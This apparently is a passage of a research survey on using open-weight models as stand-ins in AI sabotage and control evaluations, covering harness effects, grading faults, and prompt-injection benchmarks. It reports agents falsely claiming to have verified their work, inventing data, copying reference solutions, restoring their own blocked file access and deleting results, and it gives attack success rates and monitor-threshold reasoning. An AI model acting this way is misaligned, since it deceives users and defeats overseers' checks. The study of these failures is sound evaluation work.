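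Zhang and colleagues ran every task four times, so luck can't explain the largest gaps they found. Most of those gaps involve Codex CLI or DeepAgents, which Liu and Han didn't test. None of the four models' scores on the bug-fixing tasks differed by more than 11 points between OpenCode and Pi. The two sets of results are therefore compatible if most pairs of harnesses are roughly equivalent and a few harnesses suit particular models very badly.

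#### Model strength

Stronger models may also be less sensitive to the harness. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office and programming tasks. Models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses (rank correlation −0.76). Qwen3.8-27B, which is small enough for many researchers to retrain, varied the most, scoring 25.9 in one harness and 65.1 in another. The other nine models varied by 5.0 to 9.5 points.

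But two harnesses, Goose and Nanobot, account for nearly all of the Qwen model's range. In the other five it scored between 58.3 and 65.1, and a spread of 6.8 points is ordinary for this benchmark. Without the Qwen model, the correlation weakens to −0.67, which is borderline evidence with nine models.

There are clear exceptions to the pattern. On *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long office tasks in several languages, the open-weight GLM-5.1's score varied by less than one percentage point across four harnesses, while Claude Opus 4.8's varied by 22.5 points. In Li and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 5 had the widest range on Terminal-Bench 4. *It's Not the Capability* (2026) also rejects the idea that sensitivity declines steadily as models get stronger, because in its 432 runs a two-billion-parameter model was as stable as much stronger open-weight ones.

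#### Type of task

Whether a complicated harness helps a weak model depends on the task. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, compared mini-SWE-agent with the more elaborate OpenCode on ten models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families. On bug fixing, OpenCode's lead shrank from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. With the DeepSeek models, OpenCode hardly helped the weakest, helped the middle ones more, and made almost no difference to the strongest.

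Only the newest models consistently gained from OpenCode on tasks that required writing a whole program from scratch. Hu and colleagues suggest that an agent has to be good enough to use the extra tools, and that a very good agent no longer needs them on easier work. The shrinking lead on bug fixing is weak evidence by itself, since it amounts to ten tasks out of 300, a change that reruns could produce. The contrast with program writing is more convincing because it appears in both families.

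If the main tasks in sabotage tests behave like program writing, a better harness could help Kimi K3 a lot and Qwen3.5-9B hardly at all, which would widen the differences between stand-ins.

#### Quality of the harness

Some of the largest effects come from a single bad default setting. Liu and Han found that Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses on 445 tasks. In 34 of the OpenCode runs, the model hit the response length limit and the run ended because OpenCode didn't prompt it to continue. All but one of those runs failed. When Liu and Han raised the limit and reran the affected tasks, passes rose from 86 to 99 of 146 runs. This is consistent with the limit causing failures, but the increase wasn't statistically significant.

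Li and colleagues traced many of Kimi K3's failures to similar details. The model often sent an edit command without the new text. OpenHands stops an agent that repeats the same failing action, which ended 48 Kimi K3 runs. Kimi K3 avoided the error in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing. Pi sets no time limit on commands, so 34 runs in that harness waited for a final command that never finished.

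One of these was an image-editing task on which Kimi K3 made the same mistake in two harnesses. In openJiuwen, the stuck command timed out after 300 seconds, and the model then identified the problem and finished the task. In Pi, the model waited until the 40-minute deadline. The failure in Pi isn't evidence that Kimi K3 can't recover from a mistake, because the harness gave no sign that anything had gone wrong.

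How carefully researchers connect a harness to a benchmark can affect the score more than which harness they choose. Liu and Han describe an experiment by Zheng, Han and colleagues in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

### Faults in instructions, hosting, context and grading

Some failures start with an ambiguous instruction. *Evaluating Frontier-Model Agent Skills with Open-Weight Models in a Science Gateway* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 21 open-weight models could build scientific workflows from guides written by a Claude model. One guide gave a project's destination as a full path, but the tool expected a path relative to the workspace. Qwen3.5-122B put its project in the wrong place in all four runs. After the developers reworded the guide, the model used the right place in three of four runs,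 and its score on the automatic checks rose from 0.24 to 0.64.

Thareja and colleagues recorded 82 faults in their infrastructure that could have changed a score. Of these, 55 were in the software that ran or graded the tests, and 41 had first looked like failures of the model. The faults affected the closed model too. In one run, the test software didn't recognise a question from Claude Opus 5.5 and ended the run early, and Claude scored 0.179. After the researchers fixed the software, Claude scored 0.971 in a rerun.

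Hosting can cause failures that have nothing to do with the model's ability. Researchers often rent access to open-weight models instead of running them, and the connection can break partway through a response. This happened in 25 of Kimi K3's 62 Terminal-Bench 4 runs in the Pi harness, and all 25 counted as failures. Kimi K3 passed 7 of the 62 runs, or 11%. Excluding the 25 interrupted runs would raise its pass rate to 19%, almost halfway to its score in openJiuwen. The true correction is probably smaller, because harder tasks tend to take longer and so are more likely to lose the connection. Li and colleagues blame the harness for not recovering, which is fair when comparing harnesses but misleading when estimating what Kimi K3 can do.

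An open-weight model hosted by an outside provider can also become unavailable. Thareja and colleagues lost access to two of their 21 models during the study, and a third stopped responding. They could still have run the models themselves if they had the hardware.

Context limits have a more mixed effect. A context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once, and a long run can fill it. This ended 11 of 45 runs with Qwen3.8-27B in mini-SWE-agent, which never shortens the history. But Liu and Han found that most of these runs were on tasks the model also failed in the other two harnesses, so the window often filled because the run was already going badly.

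Shortening the history can also lower scores. When Hu and colleagues added automatic compression to mini-SWE-agent, program-writing scores fell by 4.9 points for one model and 3.9 for another, probably because the agent lost details it needed later. Li and colleagues found that openJiuwen compressed the history in only one of Kimi K3's 63 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks, so compression can't explain that model's failures there.

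Graders can reject correct work. Dan and colleagues reviewed the 731 tasks of the original SWE-Bench Pro and repaired or removed 480 of them. The main problem in 141 tasks was that the tests required something the instruction never mentioned. In one of these tasks, the agent had to list an application as "Sample", but the instruction led agents to write "Sample.app". No agent solved the task until the engineers corrected the instruction, and then five out of five did. The old grader also failed 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 because it couldn't apply its own tests to files the agents had edited.

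Faults like these probably make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. If a grader wrongly rejects a fifth of correct solutions, an agent that solves 60% of tasks appears to solve 48%, and one that solves 15% appears to solve 12%. The gap between them shrinks from 45 points to 36. Other set-up faults raise scores. Before Dan and colleagues cut off internet access, one frontier model copied reference solutions from the web for 351 of the tasks it solved, and it solved only 237 of those once the source was blocked.

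### What agents do when they fail

Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) examined 310 runs in which agents tried to diagnose faults in computer systems, in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*. They sorted the problems in each run into 14 types, such as repeating a step or stopping too soon. In the table, recall is the share of correct answers that an agent found.

| Model | Average recall | Types of failure per failed run | Runs that lost earlier history |
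|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash (closed) | 75.5% | 2.6 | 0% |
| Kimi-K2 (open-weight) | 28.6% | 4.7 | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (open-weight) | 12.4% | 5.3 | 24% |

Gemini-3-Flash typically failed because of one isolated mistake, often a poor check of its own answer. In GPT-OSS-120B's runs, an early error tended to lead to others. GPT-OSS-120B described one plan and then did something else in 94% of its runs, compared with 31% for Gemini-3-Flash. Kimi-K2 did so in 92% of its failed runs. In about a quarter of those, it also abandoned the original problem, often to debug its own scripts after a minor error.

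These counts don't separate the effect of the model from that of the set-up, since all three models ran in an agent built with OpenAI's Codex. The set-up may have hurt Kimi-K2 in particular, because Zhang and colleagues found that its successor, Kimi K2.7, did very badly in Codex CLI on some benchmarks. Unfamiliarity with another developer's harness is a less likely explanation for GPT-OSS-120B's results, because OpenAI made that model too.

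Many of these habits also appear in successful runs. Kimi-K2 repeated steps in over 90% of its successful runs. Sometimes it had good reason to, since an engineer may need to check a reading several times to see whether a system has settled. Losing the history and not knowing when to stop were more closely associated with failure.

For *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) read 900 runs by three open-weight models on simple file and database tasks. The smallest model, IBM's Granite 4 Small, once left the final bracket off a command. The harness flagged the command as invalid, but the model tried 19 more times without fixing the bracket before it ran out of turns.

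Granite also invented data. When asked to analyse spreadsheets, it sometimes created a database, filled it with a few made-up rows and answered from those. In another run, its program added two invented numbers and crashed because of a formatting error. Granite checked that it could run a trivial program, then wrote the sum of the two invented numbers into the answer file.

Model size was a poor predictor of performance. DeepSeek V3.1 scored 92.2% on the full benchmark and DeepSeek V3 scored 59.4%, although both have the same architecture. Roig attributes the difference to additional training. Granite, with 32 billion parameters, scored 58.5%, about the same as the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek V3.

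On short tasks, models seem to invent results much less often than they skip steps. In *ToolFailBench*, Soni (2026) gave 19 models 1,000 single questions, 750 of which required a tool. Depending on the model, 12% to 29% of the answers to those 750 questions involved no valid tool call. In at most 2.4%, the model called the tool and then added invented information. The 2.4% figure probably understates how often the models made things up, because a model that skips the tool may also invent its answer, which Soni counts as a skip.

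Open-weight models did about as well as closed ones on these questions. Qwen3.6-27B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both used tools correctly 79% of the time, and the best model, Grok-4.3, scored 86%. Weak use of a single tool therefore probably doesn't explain most of the gap on long tasks, where an agent also has to keep track of what it has done and recover from errors.

False claims of completion are common even among stronger agents. Li and colleagues read all 45 of Kimi K3's failed Terminal-Bench 4 runs in openJiuwen. Thirty-five ended with a final report, and in every report the agent claimed to have verified all the requirements. In three cases, the agent had noticed a discrepancy and explained it away. In the others, its checks had usually missed the problem. On one task, the agent had to reproduce a video signal exactly, and it got a perfect match by comparing two different frames.

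Most benchmarks give no credit for admitting failure. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) points out that common tool-use tests give the same score to a made-up result and an honest report of a failed tool if both answers are wrong. A main-task pass rate doesn't separate the two either. Two agents that each pass 10% of tasks could differ widely in how often they mislead the user about the other 90%.

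### Which honest failures could look like sabotage

None of these researchers measured how suspicious the failed runs would look to a monitor, so the link between these failures and detection is an inference. The false reports are the most likely to raise suspicion, because a monitor could reasonably flag a run as deceptive when a failed test is followed by a claim that everything works. A lie-detection probe might not flag a false report if the agent trusted its own faulty check, because the agent wasn't lying.

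Invented data and mismatches between plan and action could raise the same suspicion. If an agent says it will read a log and then edits a file, a monitor can't easily tell whether the agent is confused or hiding something. An agent that debugs its own scripts would also look odd, since debugging takes it away from the work the user asked for.

Some honest agents, meaning those given no harmful goal, do things that look worse than confusion. Thareja and colleagues blocked access to a set of example files to test whether the examples helped. In 13 of 48 runs, the agents read the files anyway, and in nine of those the agent restored its own access. Their instructions told them to read a template first, so they were removing an obstacle to their assigned work. In another part of the study, an agent's process emptied a home directory and deleted 13 hours of results. A monitor would have good reason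 to flag both kinds of run.

The agents that got around the block were among the best of the 21 open-weight models. This kind of suspicious behaviour may therefore become more common as agents get better at overcoming obstacles, while invented data and lost history may become rarer. A frontier agent's honest runs could be as hard to tell from sabotage as a weak agent's, but for different reasons.

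Each repeated command probably looks less suspicious on its own, but the repetition makes runs longer. Dan and colleagues found that the typical failed run contained 1.6 to 2.0 times as much model-written text as the typical successful run by the same model in the same harness. More steps give a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. Skipped tools and early stops give a monitor less to flag, unless it is checking for deliberate underperformance, since both are expected signs of it.

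If a set-up fault causes the suspicious behaviour, it affects the detection results as well as the pass rate. For example, a harness that hides error messages could make honest runs more erratic. Keeping the false-positive rate fixed would then require a higher threshold, and the monitor would miss more sabotage. Repairing the harness might therefore improve the monitor's measured performance without any change to the monitor.

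### Separating set-up faults from model limits

A researcher can test the grader without an agent by giving it a known correct solution and then an empty one. Dan and colleagues made sure that the correct solution passed and the empty one failed on every task. This check misses tests that require something the instruction leaves out, because the known solution already meets that requirement. To catch those, they had a second engineer solve the rewritten task from its text alone. A strong closed agent is a cheaper substitute for the engineer. If it fails a task that looks easy, the researcher should check the task itself for problems.

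It also helps to record whether each run finished normally or ended because of a time limit, a full context window, a cut-off response or a lost connection. Thareja and colleagues warn that "a ceiling looks like a low score", since a run that hits a limit can score as badly as a hopeless attempt. Soni left three models out of the main comparison for related reasons. Two wrote text that resembled tool calls but didn't run properly, and faulty text conversion garbled the third's output.

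Any rule for excluding or repeating runs should apply to every model in the same way, and the researcher should report results with and without the exclusions. Unlike a faulty connection, a context window that fills because the agent kept repeating the same steps is evidence about the model. Excluding runs that fail this way can make a weak agent look better than it is, as happened with the smallest Qwen model in SHADE-Arena. Normal endings don't rule out a fault in the set-up either, since Kimi K2.7 scored 12 on ClawMark even though all its runs ended normally.

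When many failures seem to have the same cause, changing only that cause is more informative than changing the whole harness. The researcher could raise the response limit, add a timeout or reword one instruction, then rerun the affected tasks with and without the change. Thareja and colleagues advise trying each change on several models, because one of their changes helped one model substantially, another partly and a third not at all.

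If no likely cause stands out, trying a second harness is a reasonable check, but the comparison needs enough tasks. Liu and Han estimate that 445 tasks are enough to detect a difference of about five points four times out of five. BashArena is large enough. SHADE-Arena has far fewer scenarios, so a comparison there would have to rely on repeated runs and could support conclusions only about those scenarios.

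Failures that remain after these checks are more likely to come from the model, although even then a small hint can change the result. Granite passed one of Roig's database tasks in 13 of 30 runs. It passed all 30 runs of an otherwise similar version that included an instruction to look at the database's structure first. It had the necessary skills but didn't start in the right place. Researchers who want the most capable stand-in should include that kind of hint in both the honest and the attack runs, so that the side task remains the only difference between them.

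## Safety benchmarks that score useful work and harm together

An agent that does little harm in a test may be unwilling to do it or just bad at it, and a low harm rate doesn't show which. Security researchers face the same problem when they test whether an outsider can trick an agent into harming its user, or whether a user can get an agent to harm somebody else. Several of their benchmarks also score the agent's legitimate work, so they provide more evidence on whether agents can appear safe because they are incompetent. This sometimes happens, mainly when the harm is harder to carry out than the legitimate work.

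### Attacks that agents start but don't finish

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) tested web agents on working copies of a code-hosting site and a discussion forum. In each of 84 cases, the user gave the agent a simple job, such as upvoting a post, and an outsider had planted a harmful instruction on the page, an attack known as prompt injection. The benchmark separately scores whether the agent starts to follow the outsider's instruction and whether it achieves the outsider's goal.

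Agents started on the harmful goal in 16% to 86% of cases, depending on the model and set-up, but achieved it in only 0% to 17%. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security by incompetence" in the published version. The table shows one set-up per model, with no added warning about planted instructions.

| Model | Started the harm | Completed it | Completed, as a share of starts | User's job done |
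|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 86% | 17% | 19% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58% | 6% | 10% | 56% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 4% | 7% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 43% | 4% | 8% | 69% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35% | 2% | 7% | 75% |

Only o1 stands out in the second and third columns, because the other four models completed two to five attacks each. But o1 ran in a different harness from the others, which may explain part of its higher completion rate.

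There is more direct evidence that the agents were limited by ability. Evtimov and colleagues labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand and found that, after it started following the attacker's instruction, it often clicked on something irrelevant while still reasoning about the harmful goal. On harder web tasks with no attack, the best agent passed only 21%.

The number of attacks an agent starts can also be a poor guide to the harm it does. When Evtimov and colleagues moved some of o1's instructions to a different part of its prompt, the number of attacks it started fell from 72 to 49, but the number it completed fell only from 14 to 13. o1 probably would not have completed most of the attacks that this change prevented.

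These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their low completion rates are weak evidence about current agents. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested GPT-6-generation models on tasks with physical consequences. None of them refused, and attacks succeeded in 72% to 94% of runs. The tasks differ too much from WASP's for the difference in rates to measure progress, but incompetence clearly gave these newer agents little protection. The paper argues that a more capable agent is more likely to complete a harmful task.

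### More capable agents can do more harm

Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, found a similar pattern in teams of agents, where models that produced better work were also more vulnerable to attack. They made one agent in each team adversarial and had it try to persuade the others to take one of 238 harmful actions. An attack counted as successful if it worked from at least one position in the team. The success rate was 68% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 82% for the 70-billion one, compared with 62% for GPT-4o mini and 76% for GPT-4.1.

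The adversarial agent ran on the same model as its targets, so a stronger model also meant a more persuasive attacker. Another experiment avoided this by adding a fixed harmful instruction to the user's request. The rates were 52% for the small Llama model and 64% for the large one, so most of the gap remained. But when the instruction came through a corrupted tool, the rates were only 28% and 31%. A more persuasive attacker therefore doesn't explain the whole difference between the Llama models, although the difference depends a lot on how the instruction reaches the agent.

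The newer Qwen3 was less vulnerable overall than Qwen2.5, with a rate of 40% compared with 71%. Nöther and colleagues suggest that Qwen3's training in step-by-step reasoning made it harder to manipulate. But in the travel-planning environment, Qwen3 had the highest rate of any model, at 95%.

### When ability limits harm

In WASP, agents completed the user's task far more often than they achieved the attacker's goal. In SHADE-Arena, by contrast, Qwen3.5-397B completed far more harmful side tasks than main tasks. Much of this difference comes from how demanding the tasks are. For WASP, Evtimov and colleagues chose easy user tasks, while most of the attacker's goals took several steps. In SHADE-Arena, the harmful side task is often smaller than the main task.

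It helps to split the harm rate into three parts. Let r be the chance that the agent comes across the harmful instruction, s the chance that it then starts to follow it, and f the chance that it finishes. The harm rate is

r × s × f.

Ability mostly affects r and f, since a weak agent may never open the right file or may lose track of the task halfway through. Safety training mostly affects s. These effects overlap, because an agent may need some ability to recognise that an instruction is harmful, and a safety-trained agent may stop partway.

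In the WASP results for o1, r × s was 0.86 and f was 0.19. An agent that was just as easy to mislead but always finished what it started would do harm in 86% of cases, about five times as often as o1. In SHADE-Arena, Kimi K3 completed about 84% of the side tasks it started, so an agent that always finished them would do only 1.2 times as much harm. Ability therefore strongly limits harm when f is low. Once agents finish most of what they start, further differences in harm must come mainly from how often they come across the instruction and how often they follow it.

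A researcher can't tell which situation applies from the main-task pass rate, because it measures how often the agent finishes the legitimate work, and f may be much higher or lower than that rate.

### DTap: a weak agent that was still harmful

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, provide the clearest evidence against relying on incompetence to keep agents safe. They tested eight combinations of model and harness on 2,806 ordinary tasks and 3,876 attacks in 14 domains. The attacks were either indirect, where an outsider plants the harmful instruction, or direct, where the user asks for the harm.

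The open-weight GPT-OSS-120B was by far the weakest of the eight at ordinary work. The table compares it with GPT-5.2, a closed model run in the same harness. Each cell lists GPT-OSS-120B's figure first and GPT-5.2's second.

| Domain | Ordinary tasks completed | Indirect attacks completed | Direct attacks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 domains | 36% / 81% | 29% / 47% | 47% / 59% |
| Finance | 13% / 98% | 34% / 40% | 38% / 52% |
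| Legal | 10% / 86% | 31% / 66% | 61% / 60% |
| Telecom | 65% / 72% | 53% / 43% | 56% / 61% |
| File system | 62% / 80% | 33% / 44% | 70% / 84% |

Across all domains, GPT-OSS-120B completed less than half as much ordinary work as GPT-5.2, but about three fifths as many indirect attacks and four fifths as many direct ones. Its weakness reduced harm somewhat, but much less than it reduced useful work.

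The difference was widest in finance. GPT-OSS-120B completed about an eighth as many ordinary tasks as GPT-5.2 but five sixths as many indirect attacks. Chen and colleagues point out that a harmful action such as a single trade takes much less reasoning than a complete financial task. Anthropic's bank example has the same imbalance.

In the legal domain, GPT-OSS-120B's context window was too small for most of the ordinary work. Chen and colleagues found that the same limit made the model miss instructions that outsiders had planted, and its rate for these indirect attacks was less than half of GPT-5.2's. The limit did not protect against direct attacks, where the harmful request came from the user and the agent could hardly miss it. The two models' rates for direct attacks were about the same.

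#### Agents of similar ability

Among the more capable agents, success on ordinary tasks was a poor predictor of safety. In telecom, DeepSeek V4 Pro completed 94% of ordinary tasks, the highest share of any agent, but was also the most vulnerable to both kinds of attack, with 63% of indirect attacks and 83% of direct attacks succeeding. In the same harness, GPT-5.5 completed 89% of ordinary tasks, but only 13% of indirect attacks and 46% of direct attacks succeeded against it.

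Chen and colleagues conclude that robustness is mostly uncorrelated with usefulness. Across the eight agents, the correlation between completing ordinary tasks and completing attacks is 0.27 for indirect attacks and −0.05 for direct ones. These correlations are a weak test of whether ability affects robustness, because seven of the agents completed between 78% and 87% of ordinary tasks and only GPT-OSS-120B completed far fewer. The result mainly shows that agents of similar ability can differ widely in safety.

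In the finance results, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 97% of ordinary tasks, about the same as GPT-5.2. But it completed only 0.6% of indirect attacks, compared with 40% for GPT-5.2, and 4% of direct attacks, compared with 52%. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to safety training.

They didn't retrain a model to test this, and there are other possible causes. When GPT-5.2 moved to the harness OpenClaw, both of its finance rates fell to 26%, so the harness explains part of the gap. Claude's rates hardly changed between harnesses. Chen and colleagues also developed the attacks against GPT-5.1, which could have made them work better on related models. But the finance attacks that outsiders planted succeeded more often against Gemini 3 Pro than against the GPT models, so this probably isn't the main reason for Claude's low rates. *Skill-Inject* (2026), which plots harm against task completion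 for several models, also found large differences between model families. Safety training could plausibly explain much of this variation, but its effect hasn't been isolated from other differences between developers.

Closing the ability gap therefore wouldn't be enough to make an open-weight model a good stand-in. In the same harness, DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as much ordinary work as GPT-5.5 across all domains (83% versus 86%), but direct attacks succeeded against it about twice as often (60% versus 29%).

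#### Harm that an all-or-nothing grader misses

DTap counts an attack as successful only if the agent fully achieves the harmful goal, which can make a clumsy agent look safer than it is. Chen and colleagues read the failed direct attacks in the legal domain and counted those in which the agent had already taken a harmful action, such as sending a threatening letter.

| Model | Direct attacks completed | Failed attacks that included a harmful action | Runs with completed or partial harm |
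|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 57% of 79 | 83% |
| GPT-5.2 | 60% | 22% of 81 | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30% | 9% of 140 | 36% |

The last column combines the other two and covers 200 attacks per model. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.2 look equally harmful if only completed attacks count, but the share of runs with at least some harm was 14 percentage points higher for GPT-OSS-120B. These partial harms may be less serious than completed attacks, though the counts don't measure how much less. Someone still has to deal with a threatening letter even if the agent never finishes the attack.

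Chen and colleagues also report a breakdown that helps distinguish safe agents from incapable ones. For indirect attacks in the legal domain, they separated runs in which the agent resisted the attack and finished the user's work from runs in which it resisted but failed the work. An agent that can barely do the work can't have many runs of the first kind, however little harm it does. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted and finished in 77% of runs, and GPT-5.2 did so in 20%. Each model resisted but failed the work in another 13.5%.

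### Harm among runs that completed the task

Another approach is to measure how often agents do harm only in runs where they complete the legitimate task. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports both this rate and the rate across all runs. The benchmark tests agents that use "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. In 155 cases, the user's request is harmless, but someone has tampered with the skill or the files around it. A separate program for each case checks whether the agent did the specific harm.

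| Model and harness | Tasks completed | Harm, all runs | Harm, completed runs | Harm, other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Closed** | | | | |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 42.6% | 41.8% | 34.8% (23 of 66) | 47% |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 38.7% | 44.5% | 36.7% (22 of 60) | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini CLI | 39.4% | 48.4% | 39.3% (24 of 61) | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 40.0% | 15.5% | 24.2% (15 of 62) | 10% |
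| **Open-weight** | | | | |
| GLM-5.1, Codex | 36.1% | 50.3% | 53.6% (30 of 56) | 48% |
| GLM-5.1, Claude Code | 37.4% | 33.5% | 39.7% (23 of 58) | 30% |
| Kimi K2.5, Kimi Code CLI | 31.0% | 49.7% | 45.8% (22 of 48) | 51% |
| MiniMax M2.7, Codex | 17.4% | 33.5% | 44.4% (12 of 27) | 31% |
| MiniMax M2.7, Claude Code | 20.6% | 34.2% | 38.7% (12 of 31) | 33% |

The last column follows from the published counts.

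MiniMax M2.7 was by far the weakest model at the legitimate work, but it still did harm in about a third of its runs. In the Codex harness, it did harm 17 percentage points less often than GLM-5.1, another open-weight model. In the Claude Code harness, the two models' harm rates were within a percentage point of each other, although GLM-5.1 completed nearly twice as many tasks.

Across all nine pairings, the correlation between task completion and harm is only 0.11. It rises to 0.54 without Claude Opus 4.6. This would fit with more capable agents doing more harm unless something like safety training prevents it, but with only eight pairings, a correlation that large could easily arise by chance.

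Counting only completed runs changes the comparison between open and closed models. In the pooled runs, open-weight agents did harm in 40% of all runs and closed agents in 38%, but among completed runs the rates were 45% and 34%. Excluding Claude Opus 4.6 raises the closed agents' rates to 45% of all runs and 37% of completed runs. The open-weight agents then look safer than the remaining closed agents across all runs, but less safe among completed runs. Neither of these two gaps is clearly larger than chance would produce, so the data don't show which group is safer.

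The completed runs are also selected by main-task success, with the problems that brings. Jin and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on 60 cases with and without the attack, and its task success fell from 50% to 32%. Some attacks evidently stop the agent from finishing, and the harm rate among completed runs leaves out any harm done in unfinished runs. The samples can also be small. MiniMax M2.7 completed only 27 tasks in Codex, so the 95% interval around its 44% harm rate runs from roughly 28% to 63%.

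Counting only runs with both harm and completed work would hide even more of the harm. MiniMax M2.7 in Codex did both in 12 of its 155 runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 did both in 15. By that count the two agents look about equally safe, although MiniMax M2.7 did harm more than twice as often overall.

Factors outside the agent can also lower the harm rate. In some of GPT-5.5's runs, the provider's safety filter stopped the work before the agent could finish, and the benchmark counted these runs as having no attack. They lower both the completion rate and the harm rate but don't show what the model would have done without the filter.

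### Misled agents and agents with a hidden goal

All these agents could, in principle, have refused to do harm. They were supposed to continue with the user's request and ignore the outsider in WASP, SkillSafetyBench and DTap's indirect attacks, and to refuse the user in DTap's direct attacks. In a sabotage test, the harmful goal is part of the agent's assignment. Qwen3.5-397B started nearly every side task in SHADE-Arena, so its s was almost 1.

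The harm rates from these benchmarks therefore can't substitute for side-task rates. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 0.6% of the indirect finance attacks because it rarely followed the planted instructions, so the result provides almost no evidence of how well it would sabotage if it tried. A closed frontier agent could easily do less harm than an open-weight model used in its place when outsiders attack it, and more when a researcher assigns it a side task.

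Results also depend on how the agent learns of the harmful goal. GPT-OSS-120B escaped some attacks in the legal domain because it never took in the planted text. In a sabotage test, the side task is part of the agent's own instructions, so this protection mostly disappears, although a weak agent might still lose track of the goal during a long run. DTap's direct attacks are closer to this setup, but they don't also give the agent a legitimate job to finish.

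These benchmarks also don't require the agent to hide the harm from a monitor. A misled agent may not know there is anything to hide, and an attack can count as a success even if anyone reading the transcript would notice it immediately. An agent could therefore complete nearly every harmful task in DTap and still be easy to catch in a sabotage test.

Main-task performance is better evidence of whether an agent can finish a harmful task than of whether it will start one. Even so, a weak agent can complete a short harmful task while failing most longer legitimate ones, as GPT-OSS-120B did in finance. A low main-task pass rate is stronger evidence that the agent would also fail at the harm if the side task needs as many steps as the main task. To check which case applies, researchers can give the agent each side task openly, as its only job, and compare the pass rate with that of the main task.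 They have to count refusals separately from failed attempts.

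## Whether rankings found with weak agents hold for strong ones

Suppose safeguard A stops 90% of clumsy sabotage but only 40% of skilled sabotage, and safeguard B stops 70% of both. If 90% of an agent's sabotage is clumsy, A stops 85% overall and B stops 70%. If only 20% is clumsy, A stops 50% and B still stops 70%. A researcher who tested both safeguards on the clumsier agent would recommend A, even though B works better against the more skilled one.

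The order changes when 60% of the sabotage is clumsy, so the researcher only needs to know whether a frontier agent's share of clumsy sabotage is above or below 60%. A reversal can happen only if skill reduces one safeguard's success rate more than the other's. If A stopped 90% of clumsy and 60% of skilled sabotage, and B stopped 70% and 40%, A would rank higher for every mix.

Some real safeguards weaken more than others as attacks get stronger. *NetInjectBench* (2026) tested agents that manage computer networks, with harmful instructions planted in the material they read. With only a safety prompt, the agents took unsafe actions in 13% of weak attacks and 38% of strong ones. With a fixed list of permitted tools, the rate was 5% for both. The list was better in both cases, but a test with weak attacks alone would have badly understated its lead. However, this comparison varied the strength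 of the attack, not the skill of the agent.

### Measuring how far two rankings agree

Suppose tests with a weak agent rank five safeguards A, B, C, D, E from best to worst, and tests with a strong agent rank them B, A, C, D, E. The two rankings differ on the order of A and B but agree on the other nine of the ten pairs, so pairwise agreement is 90%.

Kendall's tau is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Here it is (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and 0 on average for unrelated ones. Unrelated rankings agree on about half their pairs by chance, so 80% agreement is a tau of only 0.6.

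With five items, luck can also produce a high tau. Of the 120 possible orders, five have a tau of at least 0.8 with any given ranking, so two unrelated rankings would agree that well about 4% of the time, and would reach at least 0.6 about 12% of the time. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared five training settings on a model with half a billion parameters and on one with 7 billion, and the two rankings had a tau of 0.8. That is reasonable evidence that the rankings are related, but it leaves a lot of doubt about how closely.

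Tau also counts every pair equally. Swapping D and E would give the same 0.8 as swapping A and B, but only the second swap would matter to a developer who just wants the best safeguard. Even that swap does little damage if A and B are nearly equal, so it helps to know how far the safeguard that ranks first with the weak agent falls short of the best one when both are tested on the strong agent.

### Defences that change places

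Comparisons of the same safeguards on several agents are easiest to find in research on planted instructions. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares its defence, TACIT, with an earlier one, CaMeL, on AgentDojo, a common benchmark in which agents do office-style tasks while outsiders try to mislead them. The table shows the share of user tasks completed.

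| Domain | Gemini 2.5 Pro: CaMeL / TACIT | o4-mini: CaMeL / TACIT |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8% / 56.9% | 62.5% / 59.0% |
| Travel | 1.4% / 64.3% | 74.3% / 68.6% |
| Workspace | 53.8% / 50.5% | 81.4% / 52.9% |
| Slack | 48.6% / 40.0% | 68.6% / 47.6% |

The order flips in banking and travel, but neither flip is strong evidence. Each banking figure comes from about 144 trials, so the standard error of a difference is around six points, larger than either gap. In travel, CaMeL's 1.4% is so far below its other scores that something specific probably went wrong. Odersky and colleagues also took CaMeL's figures from its own paper instead of rerunning it, and a constant difference between the two set-ups could by itself create or hide a flip when the scores are close.

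The workspace results are more informative, even though the order stays the same. CaMeL leads by 3 points with one model and by 29 with the other, far too large a change to be luck. This shows that how much a defence reduces usefulness can depend heavily on the agent, though it doesn't compare weak agents with strong ones, since both are closed models. The security results hardly differ, since each defence let through one attack in 1,926 trials.

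#### Fifteen open-weight agents

Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) provide a much better test in *CapLite*, because they ran five defences themselves on 15 open-weight models. All of the defences except their own, CapLite, depend on something the agent's own model writes, such as a program or a set of permissions. The table shows the share of AgentDojo tasks that four of the agents completed under attack. The last row gives their scores with no defence and no attack.

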